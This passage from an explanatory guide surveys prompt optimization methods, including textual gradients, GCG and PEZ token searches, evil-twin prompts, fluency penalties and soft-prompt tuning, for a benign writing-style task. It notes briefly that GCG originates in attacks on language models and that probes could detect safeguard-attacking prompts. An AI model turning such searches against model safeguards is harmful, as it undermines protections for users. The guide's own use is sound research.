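If written criticism worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should make a prompt worse. Melcer, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of problems: expert-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. Each run started from a plain request to answer the question and took ten steps, with three training questions per step. In "naive" runs, every new prompt replaced the old one. In "validated" runs, the model wrote three variants at each step, and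 the best replaced the old prompt only if it did better on 50 validation questions. The team ran each naive set-up 30 times and each validated set-up five times.

Wrong training answers caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of 12 comparisons. Omitting the answers reduced accuracy only in naive runs on the liar puzzles. The gradient-like procedure uses a chain of three requests, first for ways to improve the answer, then for corresponding changes to the prompt, and finally for the new prompt. Replacing the chain with a single request for a better prompt made a significant difference only in naive runs on the liar puzzles, where the chain did better (p = 0.0037). The prompts also did not overfit. Accuracy on the 30 training questions was about the same after 100 steps as after the first ten, and training on consistently wrong answers never yielded prompts that made the model reproduce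 them.

These tests could have missed small effects. The 30-run comparisons had a 79 percent chance of detecting a large effect, and the five-run comparisons had only a 12 percent chance. The results also come from a single model. They conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that older models kept improving their prompts over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a recent model writes a fairly complete prompt at the first step.

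Their explanation is that the search mostly finds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping within a length limit, and rarely learns anything from a particular question. Asking the model to improve the prompt without any training data significantly raised accuracy on the science and arithmetic problems. One of the best prompts for the liar puzzles included the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer, which helped because the model had been answering "unknown" too often. The claim came from a critic model that had wrongly labeled a puzzle solvable.

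In a follow-up on the liar puzzles, choosing among five variants per step beat naive replacement (p = 0.0014), while checking a single variant did not (p = 0.44). The benefit there seems to have come from more chances to find a good prompt.

Criticism can also be useless or harmful. In *Modular Prompt Optimization* (Sharma and Henley, 2026), TextGrad lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on a broad knowledge test from 57.2 to 56.4 percent. Criticizing each section of the prompt separately raised it to 61.5 percent.

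The editor's case differs from these experiments because her starting prompt doesn't specify the target at all. General advice might still raise her score, for instance by making every answer clearer. She can check for this by repeating the search with another writer's answers to the same questions. If the instruction from the second search scores as well on her target as the original one, the original captured little that was specific to her examples.

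### What the result implies about the target

If the search finds a readable instruction that produces the quality on new questions without quoting the saved answers, then the target had a description that the editor had failed to find. The target is no longer defined only by examples, so she can compare prompting with steering as AxBench does, by filling in the concept. An instruction that closes half the gap is a partial description.

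Some searches turn examples into descriptions. When Singhal and colleagues started PrefPO from prompts with worked examples, the optimized prompts often contained only explicit instructions. However, this was on a reasoning task, which people could have described themselves.

A failed search is much weaker evidence, because a better search might have found an instruction that works. Liu and colleagues started several methods from the same deliberately bad prompts on seven tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering. The starting prompts averaged 31.1 percent. MIPROv2 raised the average to 44.0 percent, GEPA to 70.9, and their own method, which sorts all the training errors into patterns before rewriting the prompt, to 74.7. On school mathematics, MIPROv2 reached only 37.2 percent, while GEPA found an instruction that gave 96.8. But with Qwen3 32B on the same kind of problem, GEPA ended 56 points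 below the 91.4 percent that their method reached.

Kim and Jurgens found a similar gap in descriptions of style. They had models write texts from known style instructions, then asked Ministral 8B to describe the style of each text. Its descriptions matched the true instructions less well than instructions drawn at random from the same collection did. They then trained a small network to convert a text's style vector into 20 soft-prompt vectors. Given these vectors, the same Ministral model wrote far more accurate descriptions, so it could already produce the words they required.

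Those texts were produced in a way that guaranteed a description existed, so human writing is a harder test. On human writing, the instructions recovered from style vectors produced new text whose distance from the original style was 26 percent smaller than with prompts that showed Ministral the original text and asked it to imitate it. The training instructions combined features from a list of 1,010, such as short words or repeated sentence openings, so the recovered instructions could still miss a quality that isn't on the list.

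The editor can learn more from a failed search if she also tests the search method on a target with a known description. She would write a subtle instruction, have a model produce 100 answers under it, and give the search only the answers. If the search recovers that instruction but fails on her own pairs, the failure is stronger evidence about her target. A score that stops rising as she adds candidates, starting points and stronger models is also stronger evidence. Spangher and colleagues estimated such a limit for written criteria on forum stories, but those criteria were for judging texts, and instructions for writing texts might reach a different limit.

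## Searching over tokens with gradients

When a language model searches for prompts, it finds only ones that a language model would write. If no sentence describes the editor's quality well, the best short prompt for it may be a string of tokens that no person or language model would write. An algorithm can search for such strings using gradients from the target model. This requires white-box access, but nobody has to describe the quality.

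### What the search minimizes

The search scores a prompt by how probable it makes the saved answers:

L(prompt) = − Σ log p(saved answer | prompt, question),

where the sum runs over the example pairs. This summed negative log-likelihood is the loss that soft-prompt training uses, except that the prompt must now consist of real tokens. If a prompt gives the three tokens of a very short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the whole answer has probability 0.08 and adds −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, to the loss.

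Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used this kind of loss to find substitutes for known prompts. They had the model Vicuna 7B write 100 documents under each of 100 instructions, then searched for a different prompt that made the same documents probable. They could then measure how far the new prompt's outputs were from the original's. The editor's answers came from a person, so she has no original prompt to compare against. The team also suggested fitting a prompt to a user's emails, each paired with its topic, so that the prompt and a new topic would yield an email in that user's style. This use is close to the editor's, but they did not test it.

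The choice of target output matters. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tried to make small models answer English questions in German. For each of 30 questions, Akar searched for 20 extra tokens that would make the answer begin "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). Qwen3 1.7B then answered in German 83.3 percent of the time, but Gemma 2 2B did so only 36.7 percent. Akar tried only this one sentence and notes that testing others could improve the experiment.

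The editor's loss covers whole answers, so she doesn't have to choose an opening sentence. But it also includes every fact and turn of phrase in those answers, and most of these depend on the question, so no shared prompt could predict them. As with pasted examples, no subtraction removes irrelevant features.

### Why plain gradient descent fails on text

Gradient descent repeatedly moves every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It could move a token's embedding this way, but the result would no longer be the embedding of any token. For example, suppose token a has the embedding E_a = (1, 0) and the gradient of the loss there is g = (0.5, −1). A step of size 0.1 against the gradient leads to (0.95, 0.1). If the nearest token is still a, rounding to that token returns the embedding to (1, 0) and undoes the step.

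Trying every prompt is impossible. The Llama tokenizer that Melamed and colleagues used has 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^90 prompts of 20 tokens. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that finding the best hard prompt for a task is NP-hard, and that even deciding whether a working one exists is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of such problems in reasonable time. These are worst-case results, so a search may still find a good prompt, but there is no guarantee that it is the best one.

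### Estimating the effect of a swap

Gradients can still show which tokens are worth trying. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i, where the prompt currently has token a. If the embedding changes by a small amount δ, the loss changes approximately in proportion:

L(E_a + δ) ≈ L(E_a) + δ·g,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Replacing a with another token b changes the embedding by δ = E_b − E_a. Substituting this gives the first-order estimate:

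change in loss ≈ (E_b − E_a)·g.

With the values above, two candidate tokens compare as follows.

| Candidate embedding E_b | E_b − E_a | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 + 1 = +1 |

The first swap should lower the loss by 1.5, and the second should raise it by 1.

The term E_a·g is the same for every candidate, so ranking them requires only E_b·g. Multiplying the embedding table by g gives this value for the whole vocabulary at once. Many papers describe the same calculation with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT* that looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the table. The gradient for entry b of that vector is E_b·g.

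For one example, one forward pass computes the loss and one backward pass computes the gradients at all positions. Directly testing every possible one-token swap in a 20-token prompt with a 32,000-token vocabulary would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 forward passes.

### Why the true loss must still be checked

The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly, but the loss curves. Suppose the true change in the toy example is the estimate plus the squared length of the move. A tenth of the way from a to (0, 1), the true change is −0.15 + 0.02 = −0.13, close to the estimate. At (0, 1), it is −1.5 + 2 = +0.5. A token swap always makes the full move, so the swap with the best estimate makes the prompt worse. *GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes errors in the estimate to this distance between tokens.

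The estimate also covers only one swap at a time. Two swaps that each lower the loss may raise it when made together, because changing one token changes the gradients at the other positions.

Cardoso and colleagues measured how noisy the estimate is on Gemma 2 2B. They searched for text that strongly activates chosen directions inside the model, each of which responds to some pattern in text, rather than for text that produces wanted outputs. When they drew replacement tokens from the 1,024 with the best estimates, the swaps that helped were spread almost evenly across the ranking. A few swaps near the top helped a great deal, so the top still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, well-ranked tokens helped more often than poorly ranked ones. The estimate was also too low for some useful tokens, mostly punctuation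 and formatting. If the same holds for the editor's loss, the gradient is accurate enough to shortlist tokens but not to choose among those on the shortlist.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao et al., 2017) used the first-order estimate to study how changing a few characters affects text classifiers. The method estimates the effect of every possible character change from one forward and one backward pass. To combine several changes, it uses a beam search, recomputing the gradient after each change and adding up the estimates. A misleading gradient can therefore make the search choose the wrong changes.

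*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to prompts and added the missing check. It places the same few tokens next to every input, such as after each film review in a sentiment task. It uses the gradient to shortlist k replacements for one of those tokens, then checks each one by running the model on the updated prompt, and keeps the best. It shortlists on one batch of training examples and checks on another, so a token is less likely to win because of chance features of a single batch. The final prompt is the one that scores best on withheld examples.

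Shin and colleagues tested AutoPrompt on BERT and RoBERTa, older models trained to fill in blanks. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 85.2 percent with a handwritten prompt to 91.4 percent, and BERT's from 63.2 to 82.3 percent. This task is much easier than the editor's, since the output is one of two labels and people can describe the task well.

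One later version, in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), picks one position at random in each step and keeps a replacement only if it lowers the loss.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) followed in 2023. It came out of research on attacks against language models, but it works with any loss that has a gradient, including the one for saved answers. It differs from AutoPrompt mainly in comparing swaps at all positions in the same step:

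1. Start with a prompt of fixed length, such as 20 copies of the token "x".
2. Run the model forward and backward on the training pairs, and add up the gradients at each prompt position.
3. At each position, use the first-order estimate to shortlist the k tokens predicted to lower the loss most.
4. Make B copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a random position and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
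5. Compute the true loss of every copy with forward passes.
6. Make the copy with the lowest loss the new prompt.
7. Return to step 2, and stop after T steps.

Akar used k = 256, B = 512 and T = 250. With 20 positions, the shortlists contain 5,120 possible swaps, and each step tests at most a tenth of them. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) set both k and B to 256 and ran 1,000 steps. The standard procedure replaces the current prompt with the best copy, even if that copy has a higher loss. The editor should therefore save the best prompt so far, and choose the final one by its loss on pairs she left out of the search.

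*GREATERPROMPT* (2025), a software toolkit for prompt optimization, includes a more recent method called GReaTer for tasks where a model reasons before answering. GReaTer computes the gradient of the loss over the reasoning the model has written, so a small model can improve its own prompt without criticism from a larger one.

### PEZ

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, found a way to use gradient descent on text after all. Their method, PEZ, maintains a sequence of continuous vectors, like a soft prompt, but measures each gradient at real tokens:

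1. Start with the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, and call these vectors P.
2. Replace each vector with the nearest token embedding, and call the result P′.
3. Run the model on a batch of examples with P′ as the prompt, and compute the gradient at P′.
4. Apply that gradient to P, leaving the rounded copy aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then round P one last time and return those tokens.

The toy example shows why it helps to keep P unrounded between steps. With a step size of 0.4, P moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4). The nearest token is still a, so the next gradient is again (0.5, −1), and P moves to (0.6, 0.8). Now (0, 1) is the nearest token, and the prompt changes. A method that rounded P after every step would return to (1, 0) each time, so the prompt would never change. Wen and colleagues describe this kind of stalling in earlier methods, which needed careful tuning of the step size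 to avoid it.

PEZ doesn't test a swap before making it. If the new token is worse, the gradient measured at that token may eventually push P away from it. GCG runs hundreds of forward passes per step to avoid such mistakes.

Keeping the continuous vectors helped only modestly. Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with a version of AutoPrompt that rounds after every step, using ten-token prompts for GPT-2 Large. On sorting news stories into four topics, PEZ reached 76.9 percent accuracy and the AutoPrompt version reached 74.4 percent. On film reviews, both reached about 88 percent. Soft prompts reached 92.8 percent on news and 93.4 percent on reviews, so requiring real tokens lowered accuracy considerably.

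PEZ trailed soft prompts by less when the researchers had few examples. With two examples of each news topic, or eight in all, PEZ raised accuracy from 58.3 percent to 70.9 percent by adding three tokens, while soft prompts reached 74.9 percent. With 16 examples, PEZ reached 74.2 percent and soft prompts reached 79.9 percent.

Wen and colleagues also tried a target much like the editor's, but with pictures. From several images in the same style, PEZ found a prompt that an image generator could use to draw new subjects in that style. The loss measured how closely the prompt matched the examples according to CLIP, a model that represents text and images as comparable vectors. They showed two styles and didn't score the results.

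In a separate test on reproducing individual images, they varied prompt length. Longer prompts always matched the target image better by CLIP's measure, but prompts of about 16 tokens produced the images that most resembled it. The editor may likewise find that a longer prompt lowers the loss on her saved answers without improving new ones.

### Starting points and dead ends

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even though changing two or three tokens together would help. Where it gets stuck depends largely on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt, the final scores typically differed by 20 percent of the highest score they had recorded for ordinary text. Starting from text the model had generated beat starting from random tokens in 62 percent of cases.

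Their own method, ADAPT, runs several separate groups of prompts, starts each from a search through text to which the model assigns high probability, and mixes gradient-based swaps with tokens drawn from the model's predictions. It outscored GCG on 70.4 percent of 486 internal directions. In this comparison, GCG tested only 32 candidates per step for each prompt, compared with Akar's 512.

Melamed and colleagues found that a readable starting prompt made a large difference. They showed GPT-4 the 100 documents and asked what prompt could have produced them. When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, its prompt came closer to the original prompt's behavior than GPT-4's guess did in only 54 percent of cases. When GCG started from GPT-4's guess, its prompt beat the guess in 92 percent of cases and beat the prompt from the arbitrary start in 90 percent. Those targets all had a short description that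 GPT-4 could partly recover. The editor could still start from the instruction that won 16 of 20 comparisons in the earlier search and use GCG to adjust its tokens, though the instruction would probably become harder to read.

### The cost of the search

Most of the computation goes into checking candidates. With Akar's settings, GCG tests 512 candidates in each of 250 steps, which comes to

512 × 250 = 128,000 evaluations

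for one training input. A prompt that has to work on 20 inputs needs 20 times as many, or 2.56 million. The gradients for those 20 inputs take only 250 × 20 = 5,000 forward and backward passes.

If the editor used all 100 pairs, the search would take 12.8 million evaluations. Each evaluation would process 320 tokens, 20 for the prompt and 300 for the pair, so the whole search would process about 4.1 billion. Without caching, the model would process about the same number if it answered 135,000 questions with all her pairs pasted into the prompt. Scoring a saved answer is quicker than writing a new one, though, because the model can process all its tokens in one pass instead of producing them one by one.

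She could reduce the computation by testing each step's candidates on five randomly chosen pairs, which takes 640,000 evaluations over 250 steps. A candidate might then win a step only because it does well on those five pairs, so she would need to test the most promising prompts on more pairs. She could also stop early. In an Akar run that used 20 training prompts and matched internal activations instead of outputs, the loss changed little after about 100 steps.

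PEZ uses less compute because it tests no candidates. To find prompts for transfer to other models, Wen and colleagues ran 5,000 steps with 32 examples per step, for a total of 160,000 forward and 160,000 backward passes. Their runs with 8 or 16 examples took about five minutes each on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters).

Each evaluation takes more computation on a larger model. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, ran GCG for up to 500 steps per prompt and limited their study to models of at most 3 billion parameters because of the memory and computation required. Even with the much smaller BERT and RoBERTa, Shin and colleagues' search for sentiment prompts, including trials of different settings, took two days on eight graphics processors. By comparison, the editor tested six instructions on 20 questions each in two rounds with a language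 model, which took 120 generated answers.

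## Readability and effectiveness of optimized text

Gradient searches over tokens usually produce gibberish. If the most effective prompts can only be gibberish, the editor must choose between a prompt that works well and one she can read. If the gibberish instead comes from how the search moves through possible prompts, a better search might find a prompt that is both effective and readable.

### Gibberish that works on several models

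*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) produced gibberish prompts without using the target model's gradients. It used reinforcement learning to train a small network that wrote a prompt one token at a time, with a reward based on how well the target model then did the task. With 16 training examples per class, five-token prompts gave RoBERTa-large an average accuracy of 75.8 percent on seven classification tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for handwritten prompts and 72.2 percent for examples in the prompt.

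The team also had GPT-2 XL rewrite negative reviews as positive ones, and the reverse, while keeping their content. One learned prompt was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The learned prompts averaged 61.4 on a combined score for content, style and fluency, compared with 53.4 for handwritten prompts and 34.7 for five random tokens. When the team restricted the network to fluent prompts, it produced prompts like "I love my life (". Their perplexity, which is lower for text to which a language model assigns a higher probability, fell from about 254,000 to 82. But the score for keeping the content fell from 72.1 to 52.4, and the combined score was also much lower.

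The gibberish prompts also worked on models they had not been fitted to. Two-token prompts learned on GPT-2 Large classified film reviews with 88.1 percent accuracy on that model and 87.8 percent on RoBERTa-large, a different type of model, but only 65.5 percent on the smallest GPT-2. Prompts learned on small models often did as well or better on larger ones. This transfer makes it unlikely that the prompts merely exploit quirks in one model's weights.

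### Evil twins

Melamed and colleagues call a strange prompt an "evil twin" if it produces nearly the same outputs as a natural one. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original prompt p* and its twin p:

KL(p*, p) = average of [ln P(document | p*) − ln P(document | p)],

where the average runs over documents that the model writes under p*. A document with probability 0.02 under the original and 0.01 under the twin contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every document the same probability.

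The first term doesn't depend on p, so minimizing the divergence means making the documents as probable as possible under p. The editor's token search minimizes the same loss, with her saved answers in place of the documents.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 produced the guess "What leads to the creation of new stars?" from the documents, with a divergence of 16.3. The search found a string that reads roughly "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4, so the gibberish was closer in effect than a fluent sentence with nearly the right meaning. But the original prompt is readable and has a divergence of zero. For targets like this, the best prompt is readable, and the search failed to find it. When examples define the target, the best prompt is not guaranteed to be readable.

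Twins fitted to Vicuna 7B often worked on other models. GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 percent of Gemini Pro's responses to them, 62 percent of GPT-4's own and 36 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's, compared with 71 percent of Vicuna's. The searches started from GPT-4's guesses, and many twins kept phrases that indicated the topic, such as "aerate soil", which probably helped them work on other models.

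Within the Pythia family of models, the team found that prompts transferred better from large models to small ones, the opposite of Deng and colleagues' result. Much of this difference comes from how the team measured transfer. Prompts fitted to the 70-million-parameter model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But even prompts fitted directly to the larger model had a divergence of 19.7, so that model was harder to match in any case. Compared with prompts fitted to the receiving model, prompts transferred from a smaller model had 44 percent higher divergence, and prompts transferred from a larger one had 35 percent higher divergence.

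### What the strange tokens do

Some tokens in optimized prompts have no effect on the output. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) collected 208 ten-token prompts that made Pythia 6.9B produce a chosen continuation exactly. They then deleted tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same, which shortened 73 percent of the prompts by an average of 2.6 tokens each. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar items made up 47 percent of the deleted tokens but only 24 percent of those that remained. The prompt length is fixed before the search, so every position must be filled. With an instruction-tuned model, OLMo 7B Instruct, only 27 percent of prompts contained any token that could be deleted without changing the continuation.

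The team next tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. Some tokens appear to be filler, since hundreds of substitutes left the output unchanged. Others had only a few such substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually led naturally into the output. Natural prompts were similar, and on average the team could delete 61 percent of their tokens without changing the continuation.

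In their 2025 follow-up, Melamed and colleagues measured each token's influence as the KL divergence between the outputs with and without it. They used 17 open models and a small model that they trained on children's stories. They used whole words as the small model's tokens so that its prompts would contain no word fragments. One of the small model's optimized prompts begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends with a period. Removing the period produced a divergence of 16.23, compared with 2.75 for "Bee" and 0.74 for the next most influential word. The natural sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." also depended most on its period (14.80), followed by "Tom" (7.65).

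In general, one token had far more influence than the rest. In models without instruction tuning, that token was most often a punctuation mark. Otherwise, nouns were the largest group at every level of influence. Natural prompts also relied on punctuation and nouns.

Optimized and natural prompts differed more in how rare their tokens were. For the story model and Pythia 1.4B, whose training text was available, most tokens in optimized prompts were rarer in that text than those in natural prompts. Tokens in optimized prompts were also spread more evenly over the vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means every token is equally common, optimized prompts for Pythia scored 0.93 and natural prompts scored 0.80. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models may be undertrained on rare tokens, which could give these tokens a stronger signal during the search. In that case, the search would favor rare tokens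 even where common ones would work.

One result suggests that more of the tokens affect the output. In the evil-twins experiments, Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, which generally changed the outputs of optimized prompts more than those of natural ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues point out that this test used one fixed replacement, whereas they tried thousands and found many that didn't change the output. The editor can try to simplify a strange prompt, but she has to test every change.

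### Detecting optimized prompts from activations

Melamed and colleagues also tested whether optimized prompts can be detected from a model's activations. At each layer, they recorded the activations at the prompt's last token and ranked the individual values by how much their averages differed between optimized and natural prompts. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the top few. The probes distinguished optimized from natural prompts with high accuracy, but did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from other natural prompts or from random ones. They therefore probably detect something more specific than odd text.

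Setting to zero the top-ranked numbers, which distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones, affected the model's predictions for both kinds of prompt about equally at most layers. Optimized prompts therefore do not especially depend on these numbers.

Melamed and colleagues also converted the state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions for a prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again in the last few, so the two prompts produce similar behavior through different internal states. They propose using such probes to detect prompts that attack a model's safeguards. A service that used them might also flag the editor's harmless but unreadable prompt.

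### The fluency penalty

A search can favor ordinary text by subtracting a penalty from each prompt's score:

score = effect − λ × average cross-entropy.

A token's cross-entropy is −ln of the probability a language model gives it after the preceding tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy. The number λ sets how much effect the search gives up for fluency. The editor's effect would be the log probability of her saved answers.

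The right λ is hard to guess, so Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search with eight values at once. Their method, EPO (Evolutionary Prompt Optimization), proposes token swaps as GCG does but keeps the best prompt for each λ. In one test, they searched for prompts that Pythia 12B would continue with "dog". They measured the effect as the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token, where logits are the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities. They banned the word "dog" from the prompt because the search otherwise often just repeated it. The scores below are calculated from their published effects and perplexities.

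| Prompt | Effect | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.1** |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.1 |
| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 4.57 | 8.81 | **3.69** | −4.24 | −83.6 |

Each of the three prompts scores best at one value of λ. All three lie on the frontier, the set of prompts for which the search found no alternative that was both stronger and more fluent. Most of the increase in strangeness comes among the strongest prompts, where it adds little to the effect. Moving from the second prompt to the third adds 1.33 to the effect and multiplies the perplexity by 32. An even stranger prompt adds only another 0.05 and nearly triples the perplexity.

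A measured frontier also depends on the random starting point. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on another target, a single neuron, from different starting points. The strongest activation from a prompt with cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. Relying on a single run can therefore greatly overstate how much activation is lost by requiring fluency.

### Fluent text that explains nothing

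Low cross-entropy does not guarantee that a person can understand a prompt. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found that cross-entropy agreed closely with human ratings of fluency on a sample of their texts (a correlation of 0.94). But very low values often came from repeating the same word, so they accept only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

Fluency is also a poor guide to whether a reader can tell how a prompt works. "I love my life (" is nearly normal English, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the task is to rewrite reviews. In one of Graham and colleagues' tests, a search had to change one sentence of a story about a healthcare plan so that the plan would turn out to be "rash". It inserted "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache". The sentence is nonsense, but a reader can see that it relies on the medical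 meaning of "rash". The editor would learn more from a prompt like this than from a fluent one unrelated to her answers.

### How much effect fluency costs

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a perplexity penalty to RLPrompt and fitted prompts to DistilGPT2, a very small model. On film reviews, a small penalty lowered the accuracy of five-token prompts from 81 to 71 percent and that of fifteen-token prompts from 78 to 69 percent. The penalty didn't make the prompts understandable. A five-token prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" without the penalty and "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely" with it, and one of the longer prompts consisted of "Site", "Manager" and "State" repeated several times each.

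Patel and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental, but their results don't support a claim that strong. They tested one search method on one small model, with only one penalty weak enough to leave room for the task. When the task was rewriting reviews, a penalty greatly reduced perplexity and lowered the content score by only about 10 percent.

The evil-twins experiments also found that making prompts more fluent made them moderately less effective. Twins optimized with a fluency penalty matched the original prompt less closely than unpenalized ones in 70 percent of cases, but they still beat GPT-4's readable guess in 81 percent. Melamed and colleagues also tried banning the roughly 15,000 tokens, out of 32,000, that did not occur in a sample of English text, including foreign characters and symbols. This did not significantly reduce the prompts' effectiveness, but the prompts were still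 garbled, as in "enk Years first use ob atomic weaponsandal aws".

In 2026, Cardoso and colleagues tested the penalty on prompts that activate chosen directions inside Gemma 2 2B. Adding it to GCG made the search less effective, and stronger penalties reduced its effectiveness further. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly prompts for 60 directions showed the pattern each direction responds to. A moderate penalty did not significantly improve clarity. Without a penalty, prompts that activated their direction more strongly also tended to be clearer (correlation 0.65). ADAPT, the team's stronger search method, also produced clearer prompts than GCG.

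This is good evidence that a weak search can produce obscure text and poor results. It may not fully apply to the editor's problem. An internal direction often corresponds to one recognizable pattern, so a prompt that activates it strongly has to contain that pattern. But as Cardoso and colleagues note, there may be several ways to produce a given behavior, and some may be obscure.

### Why a search misses readable prompts

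Readable prompts are so rare that a search with no preference for them will almost never end on one. Short passages of ordinary text in Thompson and colleagues' data had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, equivalent to about 40 plausible choices per token. At that rate, roughly 40^20, or 10^32, of the 10^90 possible 20-token prompts are ordinary text, which is one in 10^58.

Many prompts may also be almost equally good. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studies predictors of sequences of zeros and ones, which are simple enough that every possible prompt can be tested. Many prompts came very close to the best one, and their number grew with the permitted length. With longer prompts, the one that scored best in a limited test was often far from the true best and hard to interpret. The same might happen with language, where a gibberish prompt could score best by a margin too small to matter.

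Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, attribute unreadable prompts to this kind of ambiguity, since the task as usually posed does not determine a unique answer. They instead sample prompts according to Bayes' rule:

ln p(prompt | answers) = ln p(answers | prompt) + ln p(prompt) + constant.

Their prompts are readable and make the desired answers likely, and on a real dataset they outperform leading alternatives on several measures. This is the most direct evidence against a fixed trade-off between readability and effectiveness. *GEPA* and similar earlier search methods also write readable prompts, and *GFlowPO* (2026) reports that its optimized prompts state decision rules that handwritten instructions left implicit, and that they perform much better. But beating a handwritten instruction is easier than matching the best gibberish prompts. Graham and colleagues improved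 both fluency and effectiveness by having a language model rewrite candidates during the search.

If a language model supplies p(prompt), Bayes' rule amounts to a fluency penalty with λ equal to the number of tokens in the prompt. This penalty would be weak for the editor. Suppose a readable 20-token prompt has an average cross-entropy of 4 and a gibberish one of the same length has 10. The readable prompt then has an advantage of 20 × 6 = 120. Her 100 saved answers contain 30,000 tokens, so the gibberish prompt still scores higher if it raises the log probability of each token by more than 120/30,000 = 0.004 on average. That is an increase of about 0.4 percent in each token's probability, which she would be unlikely to notice in the answers. She could raise λ well above 20 and probably lose little that she cares about.

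Her target still differs from those in most of these experiments, where people could have described the task in a sentence. To learn how much requiring readability hurts performance in her case, she could run the search at several values of λ and from several starting points, including her best readable instruction, and grade the resulting answers on pairs she had set aside. If the readable prompts catch up as she adds runs, the earlier searches had missed good readable prompts. Otherwise, there may be no ordinary sentence of that length that produces the quality as well as gibberish does.

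## Learning soft prompts from examples

A search over tokens can only return entries from the model's vocabulary, and the best prompt for the editor's quality may lie between them. A soft prompt avoids this limit because its vectors don't have to match any token. In the earlier toy example, rounding to the nearest token undid the gradient step to (0.95, 0.1). Soft-prompt training keeps that vector and takes the next step from it.

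### Prompt tuning

The simplest training method is prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, developed on Google's T5 models. The editor would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a length m and create m vectors of width d, the width of a token embedding.
2. Take a saved pair and look up the embeddings of its question and answer.
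3. Put the m vectors in front and run the frozen model over the whole sequence.
4. Add up −log of the probability the model gave each token of the saved answer.
5. Work backward through the model to find the gradient of this sum with respect to the m vectors.
6. Move the vectors a small step against the gradient, leaving the weights alone.
7. Repeat with other pairs, and stop when the loss on pairs kept out of training no longer falls.

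The loss is the quantity in step 4 summed over all pairs, − Σ log p(saved answer | prompt, question), which the token search also minimized. Any 20-token hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt, since its embeddings are 20 vectors of the right width. The best soft prompt therefore fits the saved answers at least as well as the best hard prompt of the same length, but it may do worse on new questions.

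For a model of width 4,096, a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, about 0.001 percent as many as the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. At two bytes each, they take up 164 kilobytes. Training so few numbers saves memory. Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scaling Down to Scale Up* that a common training algorithm stores a gradient and two further values for each number it changes, but none of these for the frozen weights. The backward pass still has to run through the model, so the method requires white-box access.

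Lialin and colleagues note that prompt tuning converges slowly, which increases the computation it needs. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 steps with 32 examples each, or 960,000 forward and backward passes. With the same amount of training and 100 pairs, the editor would show the model each pair 9,600 times. That is still less than the 12.8 million evaluations that the token search described earlier would need on the same pairs.

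### Prefix tuning and P-tuning

Two other methods from 2021 put the trained numbers in different places. The table shows how many numbers each method would keep after training on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | What training changes | Numbers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Learned word | 1 input vector, used inside a sentence | 4,096 |
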